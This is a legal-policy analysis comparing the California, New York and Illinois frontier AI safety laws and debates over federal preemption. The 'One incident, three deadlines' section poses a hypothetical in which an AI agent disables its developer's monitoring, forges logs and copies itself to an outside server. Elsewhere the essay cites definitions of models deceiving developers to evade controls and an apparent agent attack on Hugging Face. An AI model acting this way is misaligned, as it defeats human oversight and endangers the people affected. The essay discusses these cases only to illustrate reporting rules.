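States that want a more durable agreement can make an interstate compact, which is a contract between states. A state can amend its version of a uniform act on its own, but it generally cannot change a compact without the other members' consent. Some compacts need approval from Congress, and courts treat those as federal law once Congress approves them. The U.S. Supreme Court can then decide what the compact means for every member, whereas the Negotiable Instruments Law had no common interpreter.

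No proposal for an interstate compact on frontier AI seems to have become prominent. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "compact" more loosely, to mean strong federal standards that would preserve state authority. A formal compact would be hard to arrange if it needed approval from Congress, which has not yet agreed on an AI safety law.

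### Prospects for a uniform frontier AI act

A uniform act on frontier AI would share some of the advantages of the Negotiable Instruments Law. AI models cross state lines as notes once did, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes their development as a national industry. Drafters could also start from the common model that Davis Wright Tremaine sees in the three existing state laws.

For some of the remaining differences, having a common answer matters more than which answer it is. For example, reasonable people could accept a reporting deadline of 72 hours, 15 days or something in between in order to have a single form and date. Utah's judges took the same view of the rule on old debts in 1912.

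But most states would gain less from adopting the same statute than they did in the 1890s. A promissory note might pass through several states, so a buyer in Ohio had reason to care about the law in each. An AI developer can often satisfy several states by following the strictest rule, so Ohio's residents already get some of the benefit of other states' laws. Ohio might still want a law so that its own attorney general could receive reports and punish violations. That is a good reason to regulate, but Ohio's law would not need to match the wording of the others.

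A broader act would be harder to agree on. The three states already differ on audits, and the contrast between the Future of Life Institute's bill and ALEC's toolkit suggests that liability is even more divisive. An act that tried to settle these questions could, like the software act, face organised opponents in every legislature. Colorado passed a broad AI law with extensive duties for developers, but by September 2025 other states had declined to copy it, and Colorado's leaders were considering changes before it took effect.

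Uniform acts are also slow to update, which is a problem for AI laws because they depend on measures such as computing power that may soon be out of date. The Negotiable Instruments Law, by contrast, codified rules that courts had tested for generations. The ULC approved its update to the 1983 act on property for children only in 2026, and each state must now decide whether to adopt it. If drafters had to revise a frontier AI act every two or three years, some states would probably always be behind. The Carnegie Endowment also thinks that state experiments with transparency rules may be valuable in the near term, and a uniform act adopted too early would discourage them.

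Interpretations would diverge more slowly than they did under section 25, because private individuals cannot sue under the three existing laws and few cases are likely to reach court. At first, the main interpretations would come from state officials, who might disagree about what counts as a critical safety incident. Drafters could reduce this risk by replacing words like "promptly" with numbers and examples, and by telling courts to consider how other states have read the act, as modern uniform acts usually do. Some risk would remain, since section 25 seemed clear to its supporters until New York's judges noticed that it did not mention security.

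A narrow act on incident reports and published documents is therefore the most promising kind. Like the Electronic Transactions Act, it would be useful and few people would oppose its aims. But California, New York and Illinois would have to amend laws they recently passed. Developers would have the most reason to lobby for those amendments if the uniform act were less strict than the toughest current law, but legislators in the state with that law would then be hardest to persuade.

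## How alike the state frontier AI laws are

California, New York and Illinois already have nearly the same frontier AI law, although no uniform act exists for them to adopt. New York replaced much of its own text with California's, and Illinois combined parts of both.

### The three texts side by side

The table compares the wording of AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended by S.8828, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

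| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also has yearly revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
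| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
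| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits a year later |

The operations in the first row are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a general-purpose model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute in one of three ways to a disaster of the size shown in the table. It might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The three definitions of catastrophic risk differ only in how they write the numbers.

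The states also define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury or death caused by losing control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, counts only if it results in injury or death.

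Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers for failing to do so.

These laws leave much of their substance to the companies. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives real help with making a nerve agent, and another promises only to add safeguards to such a model. Both could comply with all three laws. Identical statutes therefore make companies similarly open about their safety rules, but the rules can still differ. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

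### How New York and Illinois came to copy

New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. That July, the Carnegie Endowment compared the two bills with a Michigan bill and found several overlapping features, including transparency requirements. It attributed the shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

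The first version of New York's RAISE Act was tougher than the final one. It required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying from the tech industry, as Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed it on December 19, 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law. Legislators finished the amendments on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

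The amending bill repealed and replaced the original rules. Its drafters copied the definitions and part of the preamble from California's law. Both laws contain a finding, in almost the same words, that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but not all of them disclose enough.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, cut its penalties to a tenth of their original size and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The law firm thinks the closer match may make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. New York's law is now milder, but it kept its 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's.

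New York's judges had refused to make a similar change after *Swift*. One likely reason for the difference is that New York had little to lose by giving up its own rule in 2026. The RAISE Act had not taken effect, so no company had organised its work around it and no court had interpreted it. By 1843, in contrast, the state's courts had been citing *Bay v. Coddington* for years.

Illinois's legislators adopted the definitions and framework topics that California's and New York's laws share, and chose between the two laws where they differ. The whistleblower rules and the word "approaches" match California's text, while the reporting deadline, penalties and registration scheme follow New York's. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

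OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The House passed it unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Developers had a reason to prefer a law that matched existing ones, because a third set of definitions would have meant more work for their lawyers.

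People who favour aligning the state laws do not all want the same outcome. Pritzker wanted Congress to pass a law like the states' own. An opinion article published by Fox News (2026) welcomed California's and New York's moves as steps towards "harmonization", in which the federal government would set one standard for the most powerful systems and states would handle local matters. Under that plan, the state laws would mainly be a transition to a federal one.

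### Where the texts part

Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, which will check whether a large developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and public reports, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. But because the audit mainly checks whether a developer kept its own commitments, one with a weak framework could pass easily.

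Other states may soon join Illinois in requiring audits. In September 2026 Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider independent audits for California, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The White House's SI Force also gave developers a deadline for hiring auditors that is a year earlier than Illinois's.

The difference between "approaches" and "in detail" is smaller but could cause disputes. Suppose a developer's framework states that the company "tests each model for dangerous cyber skills before release and applies proportionate safeguards". That arguably describes an approach, which is all that California and Illinois require. New York's attorney general could object that it omits which tests the company runs, what score counts as dangerous and which safeguards follow. Morrison Foerster describes the California and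 New York frameworks as identical, and a company can treat them that way if it writes one detailed framework for all three states.

California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who work on safety incidents for reporting serious dangers or violations. Both states also require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the channel as a way Illinois goes further than California. California's rules are stronger in that, if an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

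New York's RAISE Act has no such rules, though the state's attorney general runs a portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The portal does not by itself protect the jobs of workers who use it.

### One incident, three deadlines

A hypothetical incident shows how much these differences matter. Tallis, a large frontier developer in San Francisco, offers its models in all three states and uses an AI agent to write some of its own code. On Monday, April 5, 2027, the agent switches off part of the company's monitoring system, forges the logs to hide this and starts copying itself to an outside server, but nobody is hurt.

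At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, April 13, an engineer finds the forged logs and works out what happened. That gives Tallis good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. An internal review formally confirms the incident at 4 p.m. on Friday, April 16.

| | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Friday, April 16, 10 a.m. | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
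| New York | Those facts, or a determination that an incident has occurred | Friday, April 16, 10 a.m., or arguably Monday, April 19, 4 p.m. | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California | Discovery of the incident | Wednesday, April 28, or arguably Saturday, May 1 | The Office of Emergency Services |

The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois therefore differ slightly. The Illinois deadline starts running only when a developer has enough facts. New York's text gives two starting points joined by "or", and Tallis might argue that the later one applies. An official could answer that this reading would make the words about reasonable belief pointless, since a company could always wait for its own review. California's text is similarly unclear about whether Tallis "discovered" the incident when its engineer understood the logs or when the review confirmed her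 findings.

Tallis can avoid the problem by sending all three states a report by Friday morning. Each state requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, so one document would work for all three with small changes. If Tallis has told nobody by Tuesday, April 20, it has broken Illinois's and New York's laws on either reading but still has more than a week to report in California.

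Suppose Tallis also learns that the agent has got into a hospital's network and put patients in immediate danger. All three laws require Tallis to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If the agent had misbehaved only during a test designed to provoke such deception, Tallis might not have to report it to any of the three states.

None of these deadlines starts when the incident happens. Tallis's agent had eight days to act before anyone noticed, and a company with poor monitoring could take much longer. California's lawsuit over the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describes a similar delay. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack,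 days later.

The public would hear about Tallis's incident much later, and only in anonymous form. California and New York could include it in their January 2028 reports, but Illinois's first report is not due until January 2029.

### How the laws could drift apart

The three laws will be most alike at the start of 2027, before officials have applied them much. The agencies that administer them in California and Illinois mainly handle emergencies, while New York's office is part of a financial regulator. Emergency officials may see an incident report mainly as a warning, whereas financial regulators may treat it as a reason to examine the company. Each agency will also have to decide for itself what counts as a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which determines whether Tallis had anything to report.

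New York's officials have the most freedom to add to the law. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT make rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as disclosing what happened after an incident. California's law provides for regulations only to designate federal standards that developers may follow instead. DIGIT could widen the gap between New York and the other states without a legislative vote.

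The attorneys general may also differ. In November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit that will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and develop policy proposals, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's attorney general will receive every incident report directly, whereas in New York DIGIT is only required to consider passing reports on to James's office.

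California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's older, general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, perhaps because SB 53 fits the case poorly. Nobody seems to have died or been physically injured in the attack, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The attack would therefore probably count as a critical safety incident only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring. If attorneys general bring their most important cases under general laws, which differ from state to state, the similarity of the AI statutes will matter less.

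State courts could also push these laws further apart, as Florida's and Pennsylvania's courts did with the law on promissory notes before 1934, though few AI cases are likely to reach them.

The legislatures are likely to be the greatest source of change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions in the state's law every year, starting by January 1, 2027. New York's and Illinois's agencies must include any recommended changes in their annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029, respectively. These reviews sensibly address a weakness that critics saw in an earlier California bill, whose fixed computing threshold might have come to cover routine models while missing smaller, dangerous ones. But if each state updates its own law separately, the laws could become less alike.

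Suppose California raises its threshold to 10²⁷ operations in 2028 because models above 10²⁶ have become ordinary. California's law would no longer cover a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but the developer would still have to comply with New York's and Illinois's. California's department must also consider federal definitions and match them where they suit the law's purposes. If Congress enacted a definition, all three states could converge on it.

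The governors are already considering further rules. In September 2026 Newsom told California agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving the "kill switch" idea from the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that he followed this in November with a wide set of policy recommendations. Hochul has said New York could look into kill switches too, according to Spangler.

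If both states required one, they might still define it differently. California might require developers to be able to stop a planned release, for instance, while New York might require them to be able to shut down a model already in use. The states could avoid this by copying each other, as they did in 2026, but by then developers may have built their systems around one version, which would make switching more expensive.

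Sharing information could slow the drift between states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials who see how another state classifies incidents are more likely to agree with it, much as judges before the Civil War were more likely to agree when they read one another's opinions. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT send reports to "other governmental entities". The California and Illinois laws list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, so it is less clear that their officials could send reports to New York.

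### Beyond the three states

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. It mentions frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Neither state appears to have enacted its bill by early December 2026. Both legislatures finish their two-year sessions around the new year, and if the bills haven't passed by then, supporters will have to reintroduce them in 2027.

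State AI laws in general are much less alike than the frontier laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures reported in July 2025 that 38 states had adopted about 100 AI measures that year. A North Dakota law forbids using an AI-powered robot to stalk or harass someone. Arkansas passed a law on who owns AI-generated material, and Montana set requirements for AI-controlled critical infrastructure. Colorado's broad law covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and has since led to litigation.

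Totals like this, which opponents of state regulation often cite as evidence of a patchwork, include laws that cannot conflict because they apply to different conduct. A rule about stalking with robots, for example, does not make it harder for a developer to report a safety incident in New York. A better measure of fragmentation is the number of different answers that states give to the same question. The three states with laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models all define that risk the same way. They set two different deadlines for reporting an incident, or three if the "or" in New York's law has the meaning Tallis hopes it does.

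### Whether three states can set a national standard

Illinois lawmakers claim the three laws together create a de facto national standard. According to the Daily Herald, they estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the U.S. AI market, although only about 20% of Americans live there.

The 40% figure is plausible but hard to check, because the newspaper does not explain how lawmakers reached it or what they counted as the AI market. An older Brookings article, *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?*, put California's share of US economic output at 14.5%. New York and Illinois together add about 12%, so the three states produce roughly a quarter of the total. AI spending may well be more concentrated there than overall output, because of California's technology companies and New York's banks.

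The exact share matters little, though, as long as leaving a state costs a developer more than obeying its law. California alone could probably have set most of the national standard.

A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog gives another reason to expect national effects. It argues that farmers can build new pig pens to satisfy California's pork rules, but training a separate frontier model for California would cost around a billion dollars. Any state rule that changes how a company trains its model will therefore affect people everywhere. The argument is strong for rules about training, but the three laws contain few of those. They require a company to follow its own framework, and the company can leave out of that framework any training method it objects to.

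For now, the national standard consists mostly of published frameworks and reports. Other protections may apply only in the states that enacted them. A safety researcher in Texas, for example, may not be able to rely on California's whistleblower rules.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. If Tallis broke its framework once and all three states fined it the maximum for a first violation, it would pay $3 million. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 0.015% for one that takes in $20 billion. Fear of bad publicity or a larger lawsuit may do more than these fines to keep companies to their promises.

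Critics of the state laws mostly accept that the laws have national effects and object to them for that reason. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The critics have a fair point that nobody in Ohio voted for these laws, but the imposition is fairly mild so far, since the laws mainly give people there more information about the models they use.

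The objection would become much stronger if California required a kill switch. A developer would probably build the switch into the one model it offers everywhere. If California officials could order the developer to use it, they might be able to shut down a model that people in every other state rely on.

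## Federal preemption of state AI laws

If people in Ohio object to living under California's AI rules, Congress can replace those rules with a federal law that Ohio's representatives voted on. Preemption would also remove the obstacle that defeated *Swift*, because a state that preferred its own rule could no longer keep it. Since 2025, federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws through legislation, an executive order and lawsuits, but none of these attempts had succeeded by early December 2026.

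### Express and implied preemption

Even when Congress expressly preempts state law, courts must decide which state laws the statute covers. For example, a 2026 draft bill would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. That phrase would clearly cover a state limit on training data. Whether it would cover a state requirement that developers publish test results before offering a model to the public is less clear, because such a requirement affects both development and deployment.

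When preemption is implied because federal rules cover a whole field, states can often still act for reasons outside that field. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court held that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety, but it let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had adopted it to address costs rather than safety. Similarly, a state might keep a law on data centres' electricity use even if Congress took over AI safety entirely.

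A direct conflict between the two laws is simpler to resolve. Suppose a federal order required a developer to keep an incident secret for thirty days while investigators worked, but East required the developer to publish the details within ten. The developer would have to follow the federal order.

The hardest cases involve state laws that a company can obey but that obstruct a federal plan. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety systems, so the Supreme Court held that a duty to install airbags would defeat their plan. It ruled this way even though a clause in the federal statute preserved injury claims. A federal AI law could therefore displace more state law than its text suggests.

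### Floors, ceilings and moratoria

A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a ceiling is a standard they may not exceed. A moratorium stops states from regulating for a fixed period, whether or not Congress has its own rule. Suppose three states, East, West and North, regulate incident reporting differently. East requires developers to report incidents within ten days, West requires it within thirty, and North has no law. The table shows the deadline in each state if Congress chooses fifteen days or imposes a moratorium.

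| Federal law | East | West | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 30 days | No duty |
| Floor of 15 days | 10 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Ceiling of 15 days, with no federal duty to report | 15 days | 30 days | No duty |
| Floor and ceiling of 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Moratorium | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The floor raises West and North to a fifteen-day deadline but leaves East's stricter rule in place, and any state could later demand reports within a day. A developer that reports everywhere within ten days to satisfy East would notice little change. Horizontal uniformity is complete only in the last two rows. The moratorium achieves it by leaving nobody with a duty to report, so people who agree AI law should be uniform may still disagree completely about what Congress should do.

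### Why state courts could not refuse

Long before *Swift*, Virginia's highest court refused to obey a Supreme Court ruling on land that a British subject claimed under a federal treaty. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), Justice Story held that the Supreme Court could review state court decisions on questions of federal law, and the Court reversed the Virginia court. The Court had no such power over New York's courts after *Swift*, because no federal law governed whether an old debt counted as value.

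Congress later legislated on the problem Dana faced with her violin, whether a carrier could limit its liability in small print. In 1906 it passed the Carmack Amendment, which made carriers liable for goods they lost on journeys between states. The Supreme Court interpreted the amendment in *Adams Express Co. v. Croninger* (1913), after an express company lost a diamond ring on its way from Ohio to Georgia. The receipt limited the company's liability to $50, but a Kentucky court had awarded the ring's full value. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Congress had taken over the whole subject and that the limit was valid.

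Kentucky's courts had to accept that answer for every interstate package, although for more than thirty-five years they rejected the federal view of railroad taxi contracts.

A federal AI law would work the same way. Courts might disagree about its meaning for some years, since the Supreme Court takes few cases, but the Court could eventually settle the meaning nationwide. It could not do so for a state rule that went beyond a federal minimum. If East kept its ten-day deadline, East's highest court would still make the final decision on when the ten days began.

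### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. If the House version had become law, California would have had to wait until 2035 to enforce the frontier AI law it passed that September.

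President Trump then acted without Congress to discourage state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. He also threatened to withhold part of the federal broadband money from states with such laws, and told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants.

JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that the order could not preempt state laws by itself. The threat to withhold funding leaves each state to decide whether to keep its law. A state that thought its AI law was worth $4 million a year would keep it if that meant losing a $2 million grant, but might repeal it to avoid losing $5 million, even if no court had found fault with the law.

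The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It was apparently still missing in late April, when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* said it was unclear which laws the government might challenge next. New York and Illinois completed their frontier AI laws in 2026 despite the order.

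### From three years of preemption to none

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious attempt to combine preemption with federal safety rules, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of a model called Mythos and its cyber capabilities had motivated her.

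Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using or deploying them. Trahan's office said it would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. It also said state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

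Like the state laws, the federal standard would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks. It used the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophe, but its penalties were much higher, at up to $1 million a day.

On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption from the draft, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. His phrase is slightly misleading, because the draft also contained federal duties. On model development, it would have produced something close to the floor-and-ceiling row of the table.

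The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety part of the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to a release reproduced by Capitol Releases. They introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) names six sponsors, three from each party. The bill would still have set a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk. One supporter worried that it might override state laws before their federal replacements were ready.

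In separate Senate talks, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stricter bill by September. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. The government could block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The negotiators had not published any text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, so it is impossible to say which state laws the bill would have displaced.

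### Three bills that spare stronger state laws

By early December, none of the three leading frontier AI bills preempted stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
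|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, tested before internal or public use |
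| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. If it passed, Omar might have a federal claim against the chatbot company whether he sued in East or West, but only if his injury counted as the result of such an action.

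All three bills would raise the minimum in states that have no frontier law, so they would make the country more uniform in that respect. But a developer might have to satisfy a federal regulator as well as California, New York and Illinois.

It may also be hard to tell which law is stronger. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but Illinois's yearly audit is harder to compare with a federal evaluation. The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the evaluator tests what a model can do. A company that passed the federal evaluation could reasonably question the need for the audit, and Illinois could reasonably defend it because of this difference.

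Even a bill with a clause preserving stricter state laws might not protect all of them. Suppose the MONITOR Act passes, federal officials approve a model, and California orders the developer to shut the model down under a future kill-switch law. The developer could cite *Geier* and argue that California was obstructing a federal decision. California would answer that Congress had chosen to preserve stricter state laws. The outcome would depend largely on how precisely Congress had written the clause.

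### What the midterms change

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. All the pending bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Thune will no longer control the Senate's schedule, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could still follow. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably build on their own party's framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. Trahan has since dropped preemption of stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined her new bill, but she says she is still talking to him.

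A moratorium like the one in 2025 now looks very unlikely. Some preemption remains possible, because Democrats will need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. He has already accepted a good deal of federal control over AI. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise his administration's current approach to releases. Republicans may therefore be willing to accept federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states, as Obernolte was in June.

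Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it, though emergency orders to halt a model could come sooner. If it passed on July 1, 2027, that date would be January 1, 2029. Until then, existing state laws would be the main binding rules on safety frameworks.

### What *Ross* leaves of the commerce argument

Companies can also ask courts to strike down state AI laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power over commerce among the states. The rule bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law.

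The Supreme Court narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Without claiming that California favoured its own farmers, the producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that argument.

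*Ross* badly weakens the claim that California's AI law is unconstitutional simply because developers will follow it everywhere. A large state's product regulations often have national effects, and *Ross* generally permits such effects.

Two narrower arguments survive. One concerns state laws that directly control deals made elsewhere by people with no link to the state. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado relies on a footnote in *Ross* about such laws. Colorado's 2024 AI law protected any Colorado resident, apparently wherever they were. xAI gives the example of a Coloradan who visits an out-of-state office of a healthcare company with no base in Colorado. If that company used xAI's model, Grok, to make a medical decision about the visitor, xAI could be liable in Colorado.

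xAI's example is a good one, but it would not work as well against the frontier laws. A company that sells its model to New Yorkers has an obvious connection to New York, and California can regulate the many developers whose offices are there.

The other argument relies on the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this too, but only by five votes to four, and six justices wanted to keep the test in some form. xAI argues that obeying Colorado's law would force it to change Grok nationwide and perhaps retrain it, and that the benefits to Colorado are speculative because other laws already ban discrimination.

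A developer could make the same argument about training, because training a separate model for one state would be enormously expensive. The argument would be stronger against a law that orders developers to retrain their models or install a kill switch than against one that mainly requires them to publish a framework and report disasters.

A developer that won would still not get a national standard, because the court would strike down only one state's law, or part of it. Other states' laws would remain, as would the gap in federal law. Judges would also have to repeat the weighing for each new law, whereas Congress could settle the question in one statute.

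### Where the Colorado case stands

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the 2024 law was due to take effect. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Besides the commerce arguments, xAI said that the law forced it to express Colorado's views, was too vague, and violated equal protection because it allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity.

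The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state power over AI. In the memo creating the task force on state laws, the department had objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". But Jenner & Block found nothing about interstate effects in the department's complaint against Colorado. The complaint relied on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. A victory on that ground would do little to settle whether states may regulate frontier safety.

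No judge has decided any of these questions. The parties agreed to pause the case, and Chung (2026) approved the pause in *Minute Order* on April 27. Weiser may not act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. The order also covers any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session.

Colorado passed a replacement for its AI Act almost immediately, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programmes. It mainly requires companies to disclose more when an automated system contributes to a bad outcome for someone. According to the National Law Review, the change makes many of xAI's claims moot.

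The federal government was only partly responsible for the rewrite. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and legislators had already delayed it once. LexBlog attributes the substance of the rewrite mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, but says the lawsuit and the federal stance clearly sped it up. A lawsuit can therefore weaken a state law without a ruling, especially if the state's own leaders already dislike the law.

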